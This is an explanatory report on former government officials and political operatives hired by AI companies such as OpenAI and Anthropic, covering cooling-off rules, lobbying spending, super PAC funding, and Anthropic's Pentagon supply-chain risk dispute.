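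ACOBA went further and set six conditions. For two years after leaving government, Booth-Smith could not advise on policies he had been specifically involved in, or lobby contacts he had made in other governments and organisations to win business for Anthropic. He also could not deal with the UK government on the company's behalf, although ACOBA said that contact initiated by the government would not break the rules. Anthropic replied that others would do any lobbying, and Booth-Smith said it had hired a separate person to deal with the British government. These limits were stricter than those on Sunak, his former boss, which makes sense for a full-time job dealing with people outside the company. They too would have ended around July 2026. As a peer, he is still bound by the Lords' own ban on paid lobbying.

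ACOBA judged each application separately, and its letter on Sunak does not mention that his chief of staff had already joined the same company. Neither man could approach ministers, but together they knew how Britain's AI policy was made from 2022 to 2024, and a company that employs both can compare what they remember. Reviewers who consider one person at a time will tend to miss this.

George Osborne was chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, until July 2016. In December 2025 OpenAI hired him to lead OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with national governments. The two-year period covered by the rules had long passed, so he did not need official advice, and there is no published letter setting out what he may do. He left the Commons in 2017, so he does not declare his pay there.

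OpenAI is unlikely to have been rewarding him for past decisions, since the company was seven months old and had nothing to sell when he left the Treasury. His official secrets are probably of little use to it either. The reasonable objection is about access, because a former chancellor can get meetings that an ordinary salesman cannot, and his job is to win over governments. He might approach the British government, which signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025.

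In Osborne's defence, a democracy can hardly restrict people's careers for life because ministers still return their calls. Serving ministers also decide whom they see, and departments publish records of many of their meetings. A longer cooling-off period would affect a case like Osborne's only if it lasted more than nine years. The wider lobbying register that the Ethics and Integrity Commission has called for would do more.

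### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford, Anthropic's most controversial British hire, joined while still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Sunak had cited as evidence that his own knowledge was out of date. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced Clifford as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that he planned to keep the ARIA post.

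The government had agreed to this. Officials learned of the job on 31 July and assessed it under the code for board members of public bodies, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). In August they settled on safeguards: Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody could use ARIA's information to help the company.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, thought this inadequate. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who stepped aside whenever Anthropic might benefit could have missed a good deal of the agency's business.

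Clifford resigned from ARIA two days later. He said he did not want his new job to distract from its work, while the Guardian, as Stan noted, reported that MPs had forced him out. The timing suggests that the pressure mattered. His resignation did not settle the complaint about the Anthropic job itself. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argued that British start-ups would now have to compete with "the UK’s best-connected AI lobbyist", who was meant to champion them against American dominance. Onwurah also said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

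McDonald let Clifford stay at ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, but on tighter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. ACOBA had never asked for anything similar from Sunak or Booth-Smith, whose conditions relied on assurances from them and their employers.

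## Chris Lehane and the hiring of political staff from both US parties

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, left government more than twenty years before he joined the company, so no cooling-off period applied to him. He cannot have done OpenAI any favours in office because it did not exist then. Critics object to his political methods, which he learned in the White House and has since used for several companies.

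In the 1990s Lehane helped Bill Clinton's administration manage its scandals. During the Whitewater investigation into the Clintons' property dealings, he and a colleague gave reporters so many documents that a short, damaging story would be hard to write, according to a profile by the Revolving Door Project. He became Airbnb's head of policy in 2015 and fought a San Francisco ballot measure that threatened its business. In 2022 he moved to a cryptocurrency investment firm, then helped set up Fairshake, a super PAC that campaigned against candidates hostile to crypto. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

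Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane advised Sam Altman during his brief removal from OpenAI in November 2023 and joined the company early in 2024. That August he took over policy from Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official.

### Lehane's methods

Lehane once told an audience at Amherst College that people who attack you should have to "pay some type of price", at least by having their motives exposed. Some of OpenAI's opponents say the company now treats its critics this way. During the fight over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits. A sheriff's deputy brought one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode. Calvin said OpenAI was trying to intimidate supporters of SB 53, a California AI safety bill. OpenAI replied that its lawyers, not Lehane, handle subpoenas, and its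 strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called them routine.

The case against Lehane here rests mostly on resemblance. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people and still found it hard to know what part, if any, he played in particular tactics. Her article discloses that its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has also funded Encode.

It is also unclear how much Lehane changed OpenAI's policy. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to license companies that develop large language models. In 2024 OpenAI fought SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that some of its own staff supported and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. OpenAI says it opposed the bill before Lehane took charge of policy, but he had already been at the company for months, so this doesn't rule out his influence. Still, Altman might well have become less supportive of regulation without him once a bill threatened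 to impose costs on the company.

In an interview with Albergotti (2024), *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*, Lehane said the job came down to whether "democratic AI" would prevail over "autocratic AI". He wanted government to balance safety against American leadership and to help build the power supply that AI needs. His model was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, passed while he worked for Clinton. In his telling, both parties then stopped treating the web like a television station and set out to make America the centre of the internet economy. He draws on his time in government for a theory of how to regulate a new industry, rather than for secrets, and the theory suits his employer.

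Lehane's admirers include Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Steyer's group had called an OpenAI ballot measure a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo" before it and OpenAI agreed on a joint measure. Steyer told Lapowsky that Lehane "truly cares about kids and families".

### What OpenAI spends on lobbying

OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to $2.99 million in 2025, Lehane's first full year, according to the company's quarterly reports. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives $890,000 for the final quarter of 2025. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Dardari, which matches the sum of the $1.02 million it reported for the first quarter and the $1.2 million that Quartz (2026) gives for the second. Dardari also counts $660,000 in payments to outside firms, but companies are supposed to include such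 payments in their own totals, so adding the two figures would probably count some money twice.

These are modest sums for the industry. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the same six months, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Lehane's arrival can't explain a rise that OpenAI's competitors share. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, and any large company affected by them would hire lobbyists.

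OpenAI named four lobbyists in its lobbying report for the end of 2025, and Lehane was not one of them. The company left the column for former official posts blank, but Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, gives the earlier jobs of three of the four: Chan Park was general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Matt Rimkunas was deputy chief of staff to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, and Justin Oswald ran the office of the Democratic congresswoman Grace Meng. American law requires a company to list only employees who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time on lobbying. An executive can therefore direct a company's lobbying and occasionally visit the White House without being listed.

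### From preemption to "reverse federalism"

By March 2025, Lehane had visited the White House to discuss a memo of OpenAI's priorities, according to the Revolving Door Project. The priorities included preemption of state AI laws, meaning that a federal law or policy would override them. Congress considered a ten-year suspension of state AI laws that year but did not enact it.

Lehane then turned to the states. He calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which a few large states create a national standard without Congress by adopting similar rules. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* credits OpenAI with influencing the AI transparency laws of California and New York. New York Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, a safety bill, to resemble California's SB 53, and Lehane publicly praised her for it.

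The Revolving Door Project says this strategy weakens regulation, and in New York the final law was weaker than the original bill. Illinois fits that criticism less well. OpenAI first backed a bill there that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After its employees complained, it dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* calls much stronger. The employees who complained seem to have had at least as much influence in that case as the political staff.

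### The dispute over Leading the Future

In August 2025 a group of technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws. Its initial funding was more than $100 million, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, says their combined $25 million was a third of the $75 million raised. Lapowsky says the super PAC raised $125 million in 2025, which would make the couple's share a fifth.

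Its first target was Alex Bores, the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York. The group spent over $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary by just over 4,000 votes. Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, although a Palantir co-founder is one of the group's donors. Bores told Lapowsky that the group had announced its campaign so early to frighten other lawmakers.

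OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May 2026. On 1 June the company responded with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which did not mention Lehane. In it, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations".

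That statement is weakest on Lehane's role in founding Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project calls the group his "brainchild". The Revolving Door Project lists setting it up among his first acts at OpenAI, but this cannot be right because the group launched a year after he took over policy. Transformer reports more cautiously that he was one of several people who advised on its creation, and that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane "was consulted" at the start and has no current involvement. Lehane says he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way", and that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics".

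The best evidence of continuing ties comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's advocacy arm, Build American AI. In May he told Transformer in text messages that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders make every decision. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Even so, someone in his position evidently saw little difference between the two, and voters are unlikely to distinguish them more clearly.

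After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. The groups may have been following instructions, trying to please a large donor, or abandoning a position they judged had become unpopular. Public evidence indicates that Lehane helped Leading the Future get started, but does not show that OpenAI directs it.

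OpenAI (2026) named itself in a California filing as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, the committee behind the joint ballot measure. Its June statement that it had given nothing to "political candidates or campaigns" is therefore true only if "campaigns" excludes ballot measure campaigns.

Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms at over $180 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $37 million on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026, so a study of only hiring and lobbying would miss most of the money.

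### Counting the former Biden officials

Lehane is unusual because he left government long ago, while most political staff who join AI companies left office recently. The Revolving Door Project published its tracker of senior Biden officials on 3 August 2026 with 98 names, and a week later it had over 100. According to Dardari, the largest employers are OpenAI with 22 of these officials, Anthropic with 14, Meta with nine and Palantir with three. These four companies account for 48 people, about half of the list.

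The researchers searched for former executive-branch employees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. Their definition of an AI company includes start-ups, chip makers, investors, consultancies and lobbying groups.

The count provides a useful list of names, but it is hard to draw conclusions from the total. It covers only the Biden administration, so it cannot show whether Biden's officials were more interested in AI jobs than Trump's or Obama's. A change of president also puts thousands of political appointees out of work, and the list does not show how many went to banks, law firms or universities. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may partly reflect its size, since it had almost 2,000 employees by October 2024. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers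 go after federal service?* followed a more clearly defined group, 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies, and found that the post mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

The tracker does not measure influence, and the jobs it lists vary widely. Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, heads Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies, a job where contacts plainly matter. Two OpenAI recruits came from the office that distributed federal subsidies to chip makers, and they know a good deal about a supply chain the company depends on. At Meta, a former State Department official manages a child safety project, which has much less to do with access to Washington.

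### Hires that annoy the government

The Revolving Door Project worries that these recruits will help AI companies under a future Democratic president, but Anthropic's Democratic hires have probably hurt it under the current one. *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* (Varnham O'Regan) reports that Anthropic aggravated Trump officials working on AI by hiring several former Biden staff in 2025. It also reports that by June, after months of searching, the company was close to hiring a Republican to run government relations. The former Biden officials include Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, who now leads Anthropic's "beneficial deployments". Fortune (2026) suggested that the Biden hires may have contributed to the bad feeling between the company and the administration.

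David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made the quarrel public in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fearmongering" over an essay about the unpredictability of AI systems. Anthropic had also opposed the suspension of state AI laws, so it would probably have clashed with Sacks whoever it hired, but the hires made it easier to treat a policy disagreement as a partisan one.

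OpenAI has faced the same complaint. When it made Ann O'Leary vice president of global policy, the conservative podcaster Katie Miller asked, "Why are all their senior leaders anti-Trump liberals?" Elon Musk added "WokeGPT", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. O'Leary had worked for both Clintons and had been Newsom's chief of staff before she joined a law firm. Newsom is a friend of Lehane. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 helped OpenAI, but he issued it in 2024, well before O'Leary joined the company.

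OpenAI has hired more evenly from the two parties. Its recent hires for state policy include Jessica Schumer, who worked in the Obama administration and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, who worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. Its most prominent hire from the Trump administration is Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that Ball would start on 6 July 2026 and lead a new team on the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments.

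Ball reports to Kwon, not to Lehane. He told Axios (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026) that he would work on OpenAI's policy for its most advanced models and on its internal governance. He has often publicly criticised both the industry and the government, so he would be an odd choice if the company only wanted someone agreeable. But he also helped write the AI Action Plan, the national strategy under which OpenAI operates, and the permanent ban on switching sides does not cover general policy of that kind.

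### What connections are worth

A company that hires a former official gets both expertise and contacts, and outsiders can seldom tell which it is paying for. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by examining how the revenue of Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The senator's departure changes a lobbyist's connections but not their knowledge of tax law or Senate procedure.

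Revenue fell by 24% on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful. A senator might leave because his party was losing ground, which could itself reduce his former staff's revenue, so the economists also checked earlier trends and a small group of unexpected departures. An early draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reports that there was no similar decline beforehand and that revenue also fell sharply after the unexpected departures.

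The 24% figure probably understates what all of a lobbyist's connections are worth, because the lobbyists who lost one senator kept their other contacts. The study also measures what clients paid, not whether they got the laws they wanted. It covers former Senate staff who lobby for clients, whereas most people on the Revolving Door Project's list came from the executive branch and work for a single company, often in jobs that involve no lobbying.

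Still, the result roughly predicts that the contacts of Biden's former officials should be worth less while Trump is president, and those of people who served Trump should be worth more. A company that hires Biden's former officials now is therefore either paying for their expertise or preparing for a Democratic win in the next election.

### Chris Liddell and the Pentagon

Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell to its board on 13 February 2026. Liddell had been deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and, before that, chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic cited his experience in technology, public service and governance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reported that the appointment followed months of tension with the White House, and that Anthropic also employed lobbying firms with ties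 to each party.

Two weeks later the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026), the company had angered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on the company in June.

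Anthropic may have hoped that appointing Liddell would win goodwill, but any goodwill it gained did not prevent the designation. One case cannot show that such hires are useless, since the dispute might have gone worse without him, and two weeks is a very short time for a new director to change anything. But OpenAI won its classified Pentagon contract on the day of the designation, while two Clinton-era Democrats were running its policy team. The $25 million that Brockman's family had given to a pro-Trump super PAC may have helped. The most obvious difference between the companies, though, is that OpenAI accepted the words "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not.

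Courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Liddell's contacts in the White House could do little about that argument, because any company that trains and updates its own models has the same ability.
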